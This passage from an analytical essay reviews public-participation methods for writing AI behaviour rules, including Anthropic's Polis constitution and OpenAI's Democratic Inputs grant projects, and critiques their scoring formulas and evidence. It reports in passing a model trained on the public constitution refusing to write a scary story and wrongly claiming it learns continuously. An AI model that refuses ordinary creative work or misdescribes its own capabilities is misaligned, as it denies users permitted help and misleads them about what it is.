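Even without discussion, reading more than 30 statements by strangers can introduce people to new concerns and may lead some to reconsider their views. Small and colleagues write that Polis has helped to build shared understanding. But people usually spend little time on it. In Gelauff's data, the median participant's first session lasted about four minutes, and fewer than one in ten came back for a second. Anthropic's participants only read and voted, though they may have taken longer because they had been recruited for a survey.

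If reading the statements changed some people's minds, the results would not show it. If Marta, the invented participant in the forum on chatbots, took part in this exercise instead, she might agree with the third statement she sees, a seed that reads "The AI should be obedient to the user". Twenty votes later, statements about scams and self-harm might give her doubts, but Polis would already have recorded her agreement and would not show her that statement again. If she had seen it last, she might have voted against it.

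Polis shows statements in a partly random order and records the time of each vote, so the data would allow one limited test of how reading other people's statements affects votes. An analyst could compare the votes of people who saw a statement early with those of people who saw it late. Measuring the effect of discussion would require a second stage, in which the organisers invite a random half of the voters to discuss the leading statements and then ask everyone to vote again.

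### What low polarisation can and cannot mean

Huang and colleagues measured disagreement with a polarisation index:

PI = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|

The score is 0 if everyone votes the same way and 1 if the votes split evenly. The median statement scored 0.25, which is what a statement would score if 83 per cent agreed, 8 per cent disagreed and 9 per cent passed. Huang and colleagues conclude that participants tended to agree on how chatbots should behave, and that public participation "could potentially transcend partisan divides".

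The first conclusion is sound for the statements people voted on. A company could adopt a rule against helping with scams or a rule in favour of clear answers without expecting much opposition from people like these participants. The exercise also produced widely supported ideas that Anthropic's staff had not written down.

However, high agreement is normal on Polis. Gelauff found that 82 per cent of statements across the 119 conversations attracted more agreement than disagreement. Participants tend to write statements that others can accept, and moderators remove some that others would reject. A low polarisation score therefore suggests that the public is unusually united about AI only if the score is lower than is typical of Polis exercises.

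Many of the statements were also too general to oppose. The public constitution includes principles for choosing the response with "the most good qualities" and the one that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the Public model declined and the Standard model wrote one. Some people who voted for the "least scary" principle may only have meant that a chatbot should not frighten its users. Nobody asked them whether it should refuse to write horror stories, and they might have been much more divided on that. Meta's proposals were more concrete, and its American participants were divided on whether adults should be allowed to pursue romance with a chatbot.

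Agreement on separate principles does not settle conflicts between them. The public constitution favours responses that go along with the user's questions "without filter", but also rules out advice on how to carry out unlawful acts. These principles conflict when someone asks how to pick a lock. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model and that people may agree on a principle but not on how to apply it.

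A popular principle can also rest on a misunderstanding. Participants wanted responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model replied "Absolutely!" and said it learned continuously. The Standard model correctly answered that its knowledge came from its initial training and did not change with experience. The public's principle produced a misleading answer, even though the same constitution favours truthfulness in several places. A few minutes with an expert might have led participants to reword or drop the principle. These examples come from prompts the researchers designed to bring out differences between the models, so they do not show how often such problems occur.

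### The majority-rule objection

Caputo (2026) objects in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that the process amounts to "a kind of rule by the majority". The principles that most participants chose would govern the model in every conversation, including those with people who reject them. Caputo points to two statements on which the groups strongly disagreed: that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and that it should put the collective good before individual preferences or rights.

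Neither statement is in the public constitution. Huang and colleagues list the one on the collective good among those they left out for lack of consensus across the groups. Group-aware consensus is meant to exclude such statements, and it is a much stricter test than majority rule. Suppose 95 per cent of the larger group and 60 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement. Overall support is 83 per cent, enough to win an ordinary vote, but the statement scores 0.57 (0.95 × 0.60) and falls short of the 0.723 threshold. Because no group's agreement can exceed 100 per cent, a statement could reach that threshold only if at least 72.3 per cent of each group agreed.

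The reply works less well for minorities that Polis does not detect. If a tenth of each group strongly opposes a principle, the score is still about 0.81 and the principle is included. Those opponents might all share a disability or religion, but Polis groups people only by their overall voting patterns, and for privacy and ethical reasons Huang and colleagues chose not to analyse votes by demographic group. The reply also doesn't help people who didn't take part. The "least scary" rule applies to a user who wants a horror story, however many participants supported it. Caputo suggests letting people set some of the values of the AI they use, which would suit a rule about horror stories better than one about scams.

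Consensus scoring also avoids conflicts without resolving them. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, warn that selecting opinions for consensus can flatten disagreement and erase minority voices. They compared several selection rules on data from Remesh, a platform similar to Polis, and none did best on every democratic criterion. Their rule chooses opinions so that each represents a similar number of people and few are redundant. This rule would suit a report to policymakers, who can read that one group puts the collective good first and another puts individual liberty first, but a model trained on both principles would get contradictory instructions.

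Leaving both out does not make the model neutral, because users will still ask it questions in which liberty and the common good conflict, and its answers will then depend on its other principles and the rest of its training. This constitution therefore gives the least guidance on the public's most serious disagreements. *Living constitutions* (2026) argues that broad public participation cannot resolve such conflicts by itself and should feed into a deliberative body with real delegated authority.

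Polis can supply a deliberative body with an agenda. Small and colleagues describe its results as a map for later processes to use. Austria's climate assembly worked roughly this way in 2022, running five Polis conversations alongside six weekends of meetings. Anthropic and CIP could have adopted the statements that nearly everyone accepted and brought a sample of participants together to discuss the two statements on liberty and the common good.

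## Drafting rules through group dialogue: OpenAI's grant teams

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded several attempts to combine statements and votes with discussion, which Anthropic's Polis exercise lacked. OpenAI awarded $100,000 each to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants in 113 countries. The teams had about three months to build and test a method. When it invited applications, OpenAI wrote that the public's answers would matter less than progress on the methods, so the results are best read as tests of prototypes.

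OpenAI asked applicants for deliberative discussion, but only three of the ten teams had members of the public talk to one another. The table sorts the teams, based mainly on the project descriptions that OpenAI (2023) published with the teams' code.

| Contact between participants | Team | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to one another | Deliberation at Scale | Joined small video calls run by software |
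| | Rappler | Attended focus groups, online or in person |
| | Recursive Public | Voted on Polis; about 40 people in Taiwan also met in person |
| Voted on written statements | Collective Dialogues | Typed answers and voted on other people's |
| | Aligned | Proposed guidelines and rated other people's |
| | Inclusive.AI | Spread voting tokens across statements |
| Little or no contact | Case Law | Judged how an assistant should respond in sample cases |
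| | Democratic Fine-Tuning | Described their values to a chatbot |
| | Generative Social Choice | Wrote opinions for an AI system to condense into a few statements |
| | Ubuntu-AI | Supplied African creative work for training AI, in return for payment |

Discussions were also harder to record than votes. Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, found that speech-recognition software transcribed Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon poorly. Organisers who want transcripts in such languages may need to budget for human transcribers.

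### From typed answers to a draft policy

Collective Dialogues went furthest towards a usable set of rules. The team took its approach from peace negotiations, where mediators look for points both sides can accept. Lead author Andrew Konya co-founded Remesh, the company whose platform the team used. The team ran the process three times with Americans, producing guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccine information.

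*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* describes a process in which 200 to 300 people first read about AI assistants and the issue, then typed answers to a series of open questions. The early questions were about their experiences and the trade-offs, and the later ones were about what an assistant should do. After each answer, participants voted on whether they agreed with some of the other people's answers and chose between pairs of them. In a live session, a round took a few minutes. Participants then saw what share of the group agreed with them, and a moderator could add a question if an unexpected disagreement came up.

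This process was closer to an exchange of reasons than Polis is, because people could respond in one round to what they had read in the previous one. They still couldn't reply to a particular person. The team chose this design to reduce bias, but it also meant nobody had to answer an objection.

Nobody could read every answer either. Each run produced about 5,000 answers and nearly 100,000 votes, or roughly 20 votes per answer, and a statistical model predicted how everyone else would have voted. The team then ranked the answers by "max-min bridging agreement", which is the level of agreement in whichever group agrees least:

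b(i) = min(a(i,1), a(i,2), …, a(i,N))

Here a(i,j) is the share of group j that agrees with answer i. The groups were demographic, such as age groups, religions and political parties. If 90 per cent of Democrats, 85 per cent of Independents and 60 per cent of Republicans agree with an answer, it scores 0.60 and ranks below one that 70 per cent of each party accepts. Unlike Polis's group-aware consensus, the score does not shrink just because there are more groups. However, low agreement in one small group is enough to give an answer a low score. With 20 votes per answer, a group that makes up a tenth of the sample casts about two, so the estimate of its agreement depends almost entirely on the model's predictions.

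The team also proposed, but did not use, a more flexible score that takes account of each group's share of the population, s(j):

R(i) = Σ w(j) a(i,j) ÷ Σ w(j), where w(j) = e^(α(b(i) − a(i,j))) × s(j)^β

Raising α gives more weight to groups that agree less, and raising β gives more weight to large groups. Suppose one group makes up four fifths of the population and another makes up the remaining fifth, and that 90 per cent of the first and 50 per cent of the second agree with an answer. With α = 0 and β = 1, the score is the overall level of agreement, 82 per cent. With α still at 0 and β = ½, it is 77 per cent. With β = 0 and a very large α, it falls to the lower of the two groups' figures, 50 per cent. Organisers who use such a score should publish the settings and their reasons for choosing them, since the settings determine how much a minority's objection counts.

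OpenAI's language model GPT-4 then turned the highest-scoring answers into policy clauses. The team prompted it first to summarise the ideas, then to write clauses from the summary, the answers and two example clauses the team supplied. To check whether participants had asked for a clause, the software found the answer that best supported it, and GPT-4 rated from 0 to 1 how far the clause followed from that answer. The clause's justification score was this rating multiplied by the answer's bridging score.

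In the team's example, GPT-4 wrote that an assistant should provide links to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies. The supporting answer had a bridging score of 0.6 and GPT-4 rated the fit at 0.8, so the clause scored 0.48. But the answer applied only to users who clearly intended to base a health decision on vaccine information, and it didn't mention links or peer-reviewed studies. A fit of 0.8 therefore looks generous, which is a reason for people to check each clause against its supporting answer.

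The team reviewed the clauses and picked 7 to 15 of the 30 to 40 that a run typically produced. It then asked doctors, AI policy specialists, United Nations staff and other experts, all recruited through its own contacts, to improve the draft. The draft on medical advice referred to "trusted sources" without defining them. After a doctor pointed out that medicine has a rough hierarchy of evidence, the team added a clause that ranks sources from medical society guidelines down to a doctor's opinion. Most members of the public could not have written that clause, but they could still judge it afterwards.

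In a second dialogue, another sample of the public read the revised policy, raised concerns and gave reasons for and against supporting it. The team adjusted the text and collected the most widely accepted reasons on both sides. Finally, about 1,000 people read the policy and these reasons, then voted on each clause and on the policy as a whole.

A full run took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost around $10,000. Participants earned $12 to $15 an hour, so that was enough to pay each person for about half an hour. By comparison, the average participant in Meta's 2023 forum spent about two hours in discussion.

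### What support for the policies shows

Overall support was 75 per cent for the policy on medical advice, 81 per cent for the one on wars and conflicts, and 78 per cent for the one on vaccine information. At least 72 per cent of Democrats, Independents and Republicans supported each policy, and support was at least 70 per cent in every demographic group the team examined. Support for individual clauses ranged from 63 to 95 per cent.

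These percentages come from the final vote, in which people had read background information and arguments but had not exchanged reasons with anyone. They therefore measure informed opinion, not deliberated input, on a text that other people's dialogue had helped to produce. This is a reasonable way to test a draft, but it does not show whether the people in the first dialogue would have approved the final version after GPT-4, the team and the experts had changed the draft.

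Participants were also more excited and less concerned about AI than Americans in a comparable Pew Research Center survey, and those who were more optimistic about it were more likely to support the policies. The team calculates that true support could be as much as 10 per cent lower in the most skewed case, the vote on medical advice, which would still leave a clear majority in favour.

Support across parties is harder to interpret. At the programme's demo day in September 2023, whose transcript OpenAI published, the team said it was unclear whether its early success simply reflected an uncontentious topic. It chose vaccines as a tougher test, and the policy passed. But from the start, the process had selected ideas that people across groups agreed on, so it was likely to produce a broadly acceptable policy even on a divisive topic. Under one clause, assistants should trust medical journals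 over pharmaceutical companies when the two disagree, which can appeal both to people who trust vaccines and to people who distrust their manufacturers. The team acknowledges that the process does not directly handle questions that somebody has to decide without consensus.

According to OpenAI, every session included a small group who felt strongly that it was always wrong to restrict assistants from answering certain questions, and the majority outvoted them. The bridging score, like Polis's score, does little to protect a minority spread evenly across the groups it compares.

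Inclusive.AI tested a voting method that reflects how strongly people feel. Participants spread tokens across statements, and under one of the method's rules, the votes for a statement equal the square root of the tokens placed on it, so four tokens count as two votes. People who opposed all restrictions could put most of their tokens on that issue, but the square root would limit the influence they gained. Inclusive.AI found that people saw voting methods as fairer and more democratic when the methods showed strength of feeling and gave everyone an equal say.

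The Collective Dialogues team also had GPT-4 compare every clause with every article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4 found no conflicts, but it rated between 73 and 87 per cent of the pairs as neutral. The check might catch a policy that openly violates a right, but it does little to show whether a rule on medical sources is good.

### Video calls and a meeting in Taiwan

Deliberation at Scale, a largely Dutch consortium, wanted joining a discussion to be as simple as saying hello. People signed in to a web app, which matched them for small video calls facilitated by an AI system. *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day* (2023), notes by someone who followed the presentations, records that participants were meant to feel safe first, then become informed, deliberate and look for consensus. At that point the team had not decided whether to give participants information materials,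 which Meta's forum and Collective Dialogues both treated as essential.

The app, by then called Common Ground, had 449 participants in its third and final test. According to *Common Ground* (2023), an article on the technology news site Innovation Origins, they gave 6,835 opinions on 602 statements, most of which they had written themselves. Team member CeesJan Mol reported that people agreed on 226 of the statements and concluded that talking on the platform helps people form opinions.

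The count does not support that conclusion, because people might have agreed on the same 226 statements before they joined the call. Neither OpenAI nor Innovation Origins mentions asking participants the same question about chatbot rules before and after their call. The count is also imprecise, because the average statement drew about 11 opinions. If 80 per cent of 11 people agree, the margin of error is roughly 24 points either way.

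Some calls may have involved little exchange. One participant complained that others left partway through, and another wasn't sure that anyone could see their answers "because no one responded to me". A team that runs many unsupervised calls needs something like the speaking queue and prompts used at Meta's forum, and should report how many groups stayed together to the end.

Recursive Public linked online voting to a face-to-face meeting. Chatham House, a British think tank, ran it with the AI Objectives Institute and vTaiwan, a Taiwanese civic group that has used Polis for years to inform legislation. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) lists 528 people in an international group, 327 in a youth group and 212 in Taiwan, but gives the number who took part online as "700+". Participants volunteered through newsletters, social media and professional networks.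 About half of the international group worked in or around AI and about two thirds were men, so its votes do not represent public opinion.

The international group used Polis to set priorities for governing AI. Of its 389 statements, 307 reached at least 70 per cent agreement. The team then asked the other two groups the harder question of whether an AI's answers on subjects such as women's rights and LGBTQ rights should change with the local culture or law. Only 2 of the youth group's 51 statements reached 70 per cent agreement. Devine and colleagues take this as a sign that consensus on broad priorities may break down over narrower decisions.

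That is plausible, but the Taiwanese group's results complicate it. On the same question, 43 of its 75 statements reached 70 per cent. The difference may come from the participants or the statements they wrote, as well as from the question.

Counting only agreement also makes the youth group look more divided than it was. Its members voted 207 to 55 against ChatGPT giving different answers on women's rights in different countries, so 79 per cent of those who took a side were opposed. But they voted 144 to 106 in favour of AI tools reflecting religious traditions in very religious countries. A company that read only the second vote might let its chatbot's answers on women's rights vary with local tradition, which most of these participants opposed.

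The team had Claude, Anthropic's language model, summarise the youth group's votes, and found that the result closely matched its own analysts' summary. The themes may match, but Claude listed a total of 104 "disagree" votes for all the statements in favour of adapting to local context, when the one on women's rights alone had 207. Claude's 255 "agree" and 104 "disagree" votes can't be a count of people either, because they add up to more than the 327 participants. A language model can help sort statements into themes, but organisers should calculate the totals from the vote data.

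In Taiwan, about 40 people met in person to discuss three topics from the online results. Most agreed that AI companies should not decide whether an answer is biased, but they argued about who should have the final say. Most also thought that users should be able to switch between different outputs, but they disagreed on whether models should adapt to local culture by default. The meeting turned general positions into more specific disagreements, which is useful to anyone writing the rule.

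Devine and colleagues report no question that the same people answered both before and after the meeting, so it is unknown whether the meeting changed anyone's mind. They report that 36 more participants added opinions online afterwards, so comparing the overall votes would mix changes of mind with the views of newcomers. Asking the 40 attendees to vote again on the leading statements would have taken a few minutes.

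### Rating guidelines on Aligned

On Aligned, a platform by the start-up Energize AI, participants proposed guidelines for AI models. An AI system edited the proposals, partly to remove partisan language, before participants rated them. Such editing makes a guideline easier to accept but may remove the point on which people disagree, so the person who proposed it should approve the new wording.

Energize AI's code bases its scoring on the algorithm behind Community Notes, the feature on X (formerly Twitter) through which users add context to posts. That algorithm predicts each rating as a sum:

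rating = μ + i(rater) + i(guideline) + f(rater) × f(guideline)

The first term is the average rating, and the second measures how generous the rater is. The last term measures how well the guideline suits the rater's viewpoint, which the software infers from the rater's other ratings. The remaining term, i(guideline), is the appeal that shared viewpoints do not explain. A guideline that one group rates highly and the other rates poorly gets a low i(guideline), even if the first group is larger.

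Shaotran, Pesok and colleagues (2023) report in *Aligned* that tests with 680 participants produced a constitution of 30 guidelines with 93 per cent overall support. Like Collective Dialogues, the method selects what people across the spectrum already like, so the high support is partly a result of the selection. The basic design does not have participants vote, discuss and vote again, so the 93 per cent does not measure a change of opinion.

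### Changed confidence in the public

OpenAI's clearest reported finding about the effect of taking part is that participants in Deliberation at Scale and Collective Dialogues were more likely, after a session, to think that the public can help guide how AI behaves. Participants could come to think this without changing their view of a rule. For example, a participant might leave a video call still convinced that a chatbot should never suggest a dose of medicine, but impressed by how sensibly strangers had discussed it.

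| Team | Question about chatbot rules, asked twice | Question about the public's ability, asked twice |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Dialogues | Support for the finished policy, before and after rating its clauses | Yes, in the first two dialogues |
| Deliberation at Scale | None mentioned | Yes |
| Recursive Public | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Aligned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Only Collective Dialogues is known to have asked participants about rules twice. Participants exchanged no views between the two answers, so the rise in support may only show that people like a policy more once they have read it closely. The published support of 75 to 81 per cent probably comes from the second answer, since the team's session plan puts the vote on the whole policy after the clauses.

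Greater confidence in the public is still worth knowing about, because people who trust the process may be more willing to accept a rule they voted against. But the evidence that confidence increased is weak. Neither team is known to have used a control group, even though opinion shifted from day to day in some projects, and participants who have just spent half an hour giving their views have an obvious reason to say that such views are useful.

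In Collective Dialogues, 79 per cent of participants believed their contributions would be used appropriately, although OpenAI had said the experiments would not be binding. The company later consulted more than 1,000 people when revising its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

### Objectives from the public, rules from experts

Some members of the Collective Dialogues team later concluded that they had been wrong to ask the public about rules, and their new method asks the public only for objectives and leaves the rules to experts. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) argue that when people judge a rule for a chatbot, they mix up what they want to happen with what they predict the rule will do. Two people may both want a user in a mental health crisis to survive, yet disagree about whether the chatbot should give advice because one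 of them is wrong about its effects.

The team tested this on three kinds of conversation about mental health, from general questions to emergencies. A first dialogue with about 300 people produced more than 1,000 statements about good outcomes, bad outcomes and values. GPT-4 condensed the most widely accepted statements into objectives, which seven mental health experts refined. Another 300 or so people then voted on the objectives. The team kept those supported by more than 75 per cent of voters overall and more than 66 per cent in every demographic group.

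One objective was that the user should avoid impulsive actions. From it, the experts derived a rule against unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as telling someone to leave their partner. They then judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. A rule's weight is the share of experts who expected it to help minus the share who expected it to hurt, averaged over all the objectives. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, graded how well a chatbot's response followed each rule, from −1 to 1, and the software combined the grades:

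score = Σ (grade × weight) ÷ Σ weight

If a response fully follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and completely breaks one with a weight of 0.2, it scores (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. Across 65 responses, these scores correlated at 0.84 with experts' ratings of how well the responses served the objectives. A developer could therefore use the scores to train a model, or to check one before release, without an expert reading every answer.

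Between 96 and 98 per cent of participants supported the sets of objectives, compared with 76 per cent for an earlier mental health policy from the original process. Konya and colleagues suspect that removing disagreements about predictions explains the gap. The objectives are also harder to oppose, since few people want a user to act impulsively. The sample again leaned towards AI enthusiasts, but that matters less because support was at least 92 per cent in every group, including groups defined by how excited they were about AI.

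This near-unanimity applies only to the objectives. The average weight of a rule was 0.35, so experts were often unsure that a rule would help, or saw no effect on many of the objectives. Objectives can also conflict. The public wanted users to feel validated and reassured, but also wanted them not to develop a clinically inaccurate picture of mental health. When a user has diagnosed themselves wrongly, a chatbot may have to choose between the two. Participants had ranked the objectives, which could have guided that choice, but the weights count all objectives equally. The method thus separates facts from values less cleanly than it is meant to, because some questions of value still depend on the judgment of seven experts and an averaging formula.

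There is weak evidence that the experts may have judged rules better after thinking them through. They first said whether they personally supported each rule, then worked through its effect on every objective, and finally rated its importance. Their initial support correlated slightly negatively (−0.17) with how useful the rule was for predicting the experts' ratings of responses, while their later importance ratings correlated positively (0.29). Both correlations are weak, and support and importance are different questions. Asking the same question both times would have been a better test.

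## Eliciting considered values from one person at a time

Group discussion takes time to organise, and some participants say nothing. OpenAI's grants also paid for attempts to get considered answers from people thinking mostly on their own. In the most ambitious, Democratic Fine-Tuning, a chatbot interviewed 500 Americans one at a time about what matters to them. The team then combined their answers into a ranking of values for an AI system to follow.

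### The interview and the value card

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe the process in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* Lowe was a researcher at OpenAI, which funded the project, for most of the work. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on 6 January 2021. GPT-4 asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, then followed up.

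The chatbot asked follow-up questions because people who are asked about their values often answer with a slogan or a rule. Klingefjord and colleagues wanted something more specific. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as a criterion people use in making choices that matters to them for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion expresses a value. When a participant offered a rule, the chatbot could ask what good the rule protects. It could also ask for a story about the participant's own life or about someone they admire.

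GPT-4 turned the answers into a value card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The card "Igniting Curiosity" lists signs of genuine curiosity, opportunities to guide users towards their passions, and moments when a user's eyes light up, which a text chatbot cannot see. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that participants describe what they themselves would attend to, which may not suit an AI system.

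Participants could ask for changes until they were satisfied, and 97 per cent of them arrived at a card. The software looked for an existing card with the same meaning before showing a new one, so some participants approved a card that GPT-4 had written for somebody else. When the team checked these matches afterwards, 95 per cent of participants said the card represented them well.

### From cards to a moral graph

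The cards alone do not establish which value a chatbot should follow, so participants next judged whether some values are wiser than others. Value A counts as wiser than value B in a given situation if a person who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there. This may be because A captures what was important about B, or because it balances B with other concerns.

To make this judgment easier, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who move from one value to another. In one, the narrator sticks to routines, believing that discipline brings success, and ends up exhausted. A chat with a friend about astronomy then leads to hours of happy study, and the narrator concludes that curiosity works better. Each participant read three such stories and said whether the person had become wiser. If most of those who judged a story said yes, the team drew an arrow from the old value to the new one, labelled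 with the situation. The values and arrows together form what the team calls a moral graph.

The homework question produced cards on instilling discipline, igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. Participants compared curiosity with discipline, since both aim at a sense of achievement, and agreed that curiosity is wiser when motivation is the issue. They did not rank curiosity against family environment, which aims at something else.

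To find the winning values, the team used PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. Each value passes its score along its arrow to the wiser value, and a value with no outgoing arrow shares its score equally among all of them. With three values and PageRank's usual setting of 0.85, the calculation is

score(v) = 0.15/3 + 0.85 × (total score passed to v)

The middle column below has only the arrow from discipline to curiosity. The last column adds an invented arrow from curiosity to family environment.

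| Value | One arrow | Two arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Instilling discipline | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Igniting curiosity | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Fostering a healthy family environment | 0.26 | 0.47 |

With two arrows, family environment wins although nobody compared it with discipline. It would win even if 12 people had voted for the first arrow and only eight for the second, whereas a simple count of votes would favour curiosity. A value that few people thought of can therefore win, but the method assumes that if B is wiser than A and C is wiser than B, then C is wiser than A, which Klingefjord and colleagues say needs more research. In the middle column, family environment scores no better than discipline, even though nobody judged any value wiser than family environment, so a low score can simply mean that a value has no arrows.

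The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Five hundred people who each judge three stories make 1,500 judgments, an average of at most 15 per arrow. If 10 of 15 people agree, the margin of error is about 24 percentage points either way, so some arrows may not reflect a majority of the public.

The stories could also be persuading people. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and it could as easily write the reverse, such as a story about a curious child who abandons every hobby until a teacher instils some discipline. Klingefjord and colleagues say that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway participants. Showing half of the participants the reverse story would test this directly. If most people accepted both versions, the arrow would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than the participants' values.

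### What the 500 participants thought of it

The sample matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation, and the median participant finished in 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent felt well represented and 75.2 per cent had gained respect for the other participants. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's first report on the trial, adds that 71 per cent said the process had clarified their thinking.

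For comparison, the team ran two Polis exercises with 300 people each, one repeating Anthropic's and one on the abortion question. Democratic Fine-Tuning scored higher on every survey question the team reported. This is good evidence that people prefer being interviewed to voting on strangers' statements, but it doesn't show that the interviews produce better rules. Nobody had yet used a model trained on the graph, and the Meaning Alignment Institute itself expects satisfaction to fall once the graph has consequences that some people dislike.

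Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants their own value in the graph, next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought their value's position was fair. In an appendix, they describe the same figure as the share who endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own. But a participant could think the position was fair without agreeing that the other value was wiser.

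They also argue that the process identifies expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance. In 60 conversations, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The value they expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank ranking as more people's judgments came in, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. The result is promising, but it is a single case. The value came up in only 22 per cent of those conversations, about 13 people, and the others produced 19 different values. A company could not conclude that the graph generally ranks the values of women with relevant experience higher.

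The evidence that values carry over to new questions is weaker. Participants picked cards written for their own question 38.2 per cent of the time and those written for the other questions 38.3 per cent. Klingefjord and colleagues take this to mean that the cards generalise. But people would also choose this way if the cards were too vague to fit one question better than another, or if they paid little attention to the question.

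### Five statements for a hundred people

Generative Social Choice, another grant project, aimed to summarise many people's opinions in a few statements rather than find the wisest view. The summary was meant to come with a mathematical guarantee that no large like-minded group goes unrepresented. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on the question of how far chatbots should adapt to individual users.

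In a survey, 100 Americans read a short introduction and considered three scenarios. In one, a woman asks a chatbot which wine goes with fish, and the chatbot has inferred from earlier conversations that she may be pregnant. Participants then wrote the rules they would impose on chatbot companies and their arguments for those rules.

GPT-4 turned the answers into five statements, one at a time. For each, it wrote several candidates and predicted how every participant not yet assigned a statement would rate them. The software kept the candidate whose 20th-highest predicted rating was greatest, assigned it to the 20 people expected to like it most, and repeated the process with everyone else.

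Fish and colleagues prove that this procedure achieves "balanced justified representation" if the model's predictions and statements are perfect. For n people and k statements, it must be possible to assign people to statements in equal numbers so that there is no group S of at least n/k people, possible statement α and rating θ for which

rating of α ≥ θ > rating of own assigned statement, for every person in S

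With 100 people and five statements, n/k is 20. If 20 people would all give some unwritten statement at least a "mostly", at least one of them must rate their assigned statement that highly. This guarantee is weak for a group of 20, but it gets stronger as the group grows. In a group of 40, at least 21 people must rate their assigned statement that highly, because otherwise at least 20 would not, which would break the rule.

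*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this the only method so far with verifiable theoretical guarantees of representation. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model's answers. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), proves a weaker version that allows for errors. If predicted ratings are off by up to β and generated statements fall short of the best by up to δ, a group's shortfall can reach 2β + δ. For example, if both errors are half a rating point, the shortfall can reach 1.5 points.

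To check the result, the team asked another 100 people to rate the five statements and matched each statement to 20 of them. Seventy-five said their statement captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly". These figures are higher than any single statement would get, because the matching gave people statements they liked. A single statement recommending an opt-out, which GPT-4 wrote without seeing any participant's answers, still captured the views of 49 people in the first survey "perfectly". A fairer baseline would be five statements written without public input and matched in the same way.

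Four of the five statements were about privacy or users' control over their data. Fish and colleagues say that nothing in their introduction steered people towards these topics. That is doubtful, since a chatbot that guesses someone is pregnant is likely to make people think about privacy. The result does agree with the clearest finding of Meta's forum, which had ended three days before the survey began. Participants in both wanted to control what a chatbot remembers, although those in the survey had not discussed anything.

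Seven people in the second survey felt less well represented. Four of them did not trust chatbot companies to respect users' privacy choices or keep their data safe. That is a serious objection to any rule based on consent, but the guarantee does not protect a group of four. In a discussion, one of them could have raised it with the other participants.

The survey had no deliberative phase, but it included some elements of one. Participants had to give the strongest argument against their own rules and answer it, an exercise that takes almost no effort to add to a questionnaire. They also listed questions they would have liked to ask an expert, but no expert answered them.

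The software's predictions are not forecasts of what people would think after deliberating. In a later test on abortion, GPT-4o used each person's written views and their ratings of four similar statements to predict their ratings of unseen statements, with an average error of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Predicting how the same person would answer after hearing new arguments is harder, and the artificial citizens modelled on the South Korean panel failed at it.

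### Voting power and expert cases

One Inclusive.AI study combined private reflection with group discussion. In *Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024), 114 Americans looked at GPT-4's interpretation of a clip from a 2020 presidential debate. An AI system first helped each person spell out what they expected of such an interpretation. Participants then joined a group discussion and voted on how to improve the model.

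The experiment varied the voting rules. Participants had either equal numbers of tokens or an unequal split in which a fifth of them held four fifths of the tokens. Votes counted either in proportion to the number of tokens spent (weighted voting) or by the square root of that number (quadratic voting). Suppose ten people hold 1,000 tokens under the unequal split, so that two have 400 each and eight have 25 each. If the two oppose the eight and everyone spends all their tokens, the two win a weighted vote by 800 to 200. Under quadratic voting, each of the two casts 20 votes and each of the eight casts 5, so the vote is tied at 40 to 40.

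Quadratic voting strengthened participants' sense of political equality, but the four combinations of rules averaged fewer than 30 people each, so small differences between them would be unreliable. Organisers should decide how many tokens each person gets before choosing a formula, because in this example the square root reduces the power of a privileged fifth but still leaves them with as much as everyone else combined.

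In Case Law for AI Policy, a team at the University of Washington left much of the discussion to experts. *Case Repositories* (2023) describes the method. The team collects questions that people might ask an AI system, and experts in workshops identify the features that should affect the answer. A language model then varies the cases, and members of the public judge them. According to Caputo, who has since begun working with the team, the experts considered five types of response, from a warning about content policy to a specific answer with facts.

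Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether to stop paying rent. A lawyer might point out that the answer depends on where the tenant lives and whether the landlord has already gone to court. People can then judge versions of the case that differ in only one of these facts. Caputo sees an advantage in this because people may agree on particular cases even when they disagree about principles. Klingefjord and colleagues object that somebody has to decide in advance who the experts are.

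### Is a private interview deliberation?

Value cards are not deliberated input, because participants received no briefing and exchanged no reasons with anyone who disagreed. The chatbot asked for reasons but was not meant to argue back. The stories did contain reasons, and Klingefjord and colleagues compare them to the learning in deliberative democracy. But GPT-4 wrote those reasons, and participants read them only after approving their cards.

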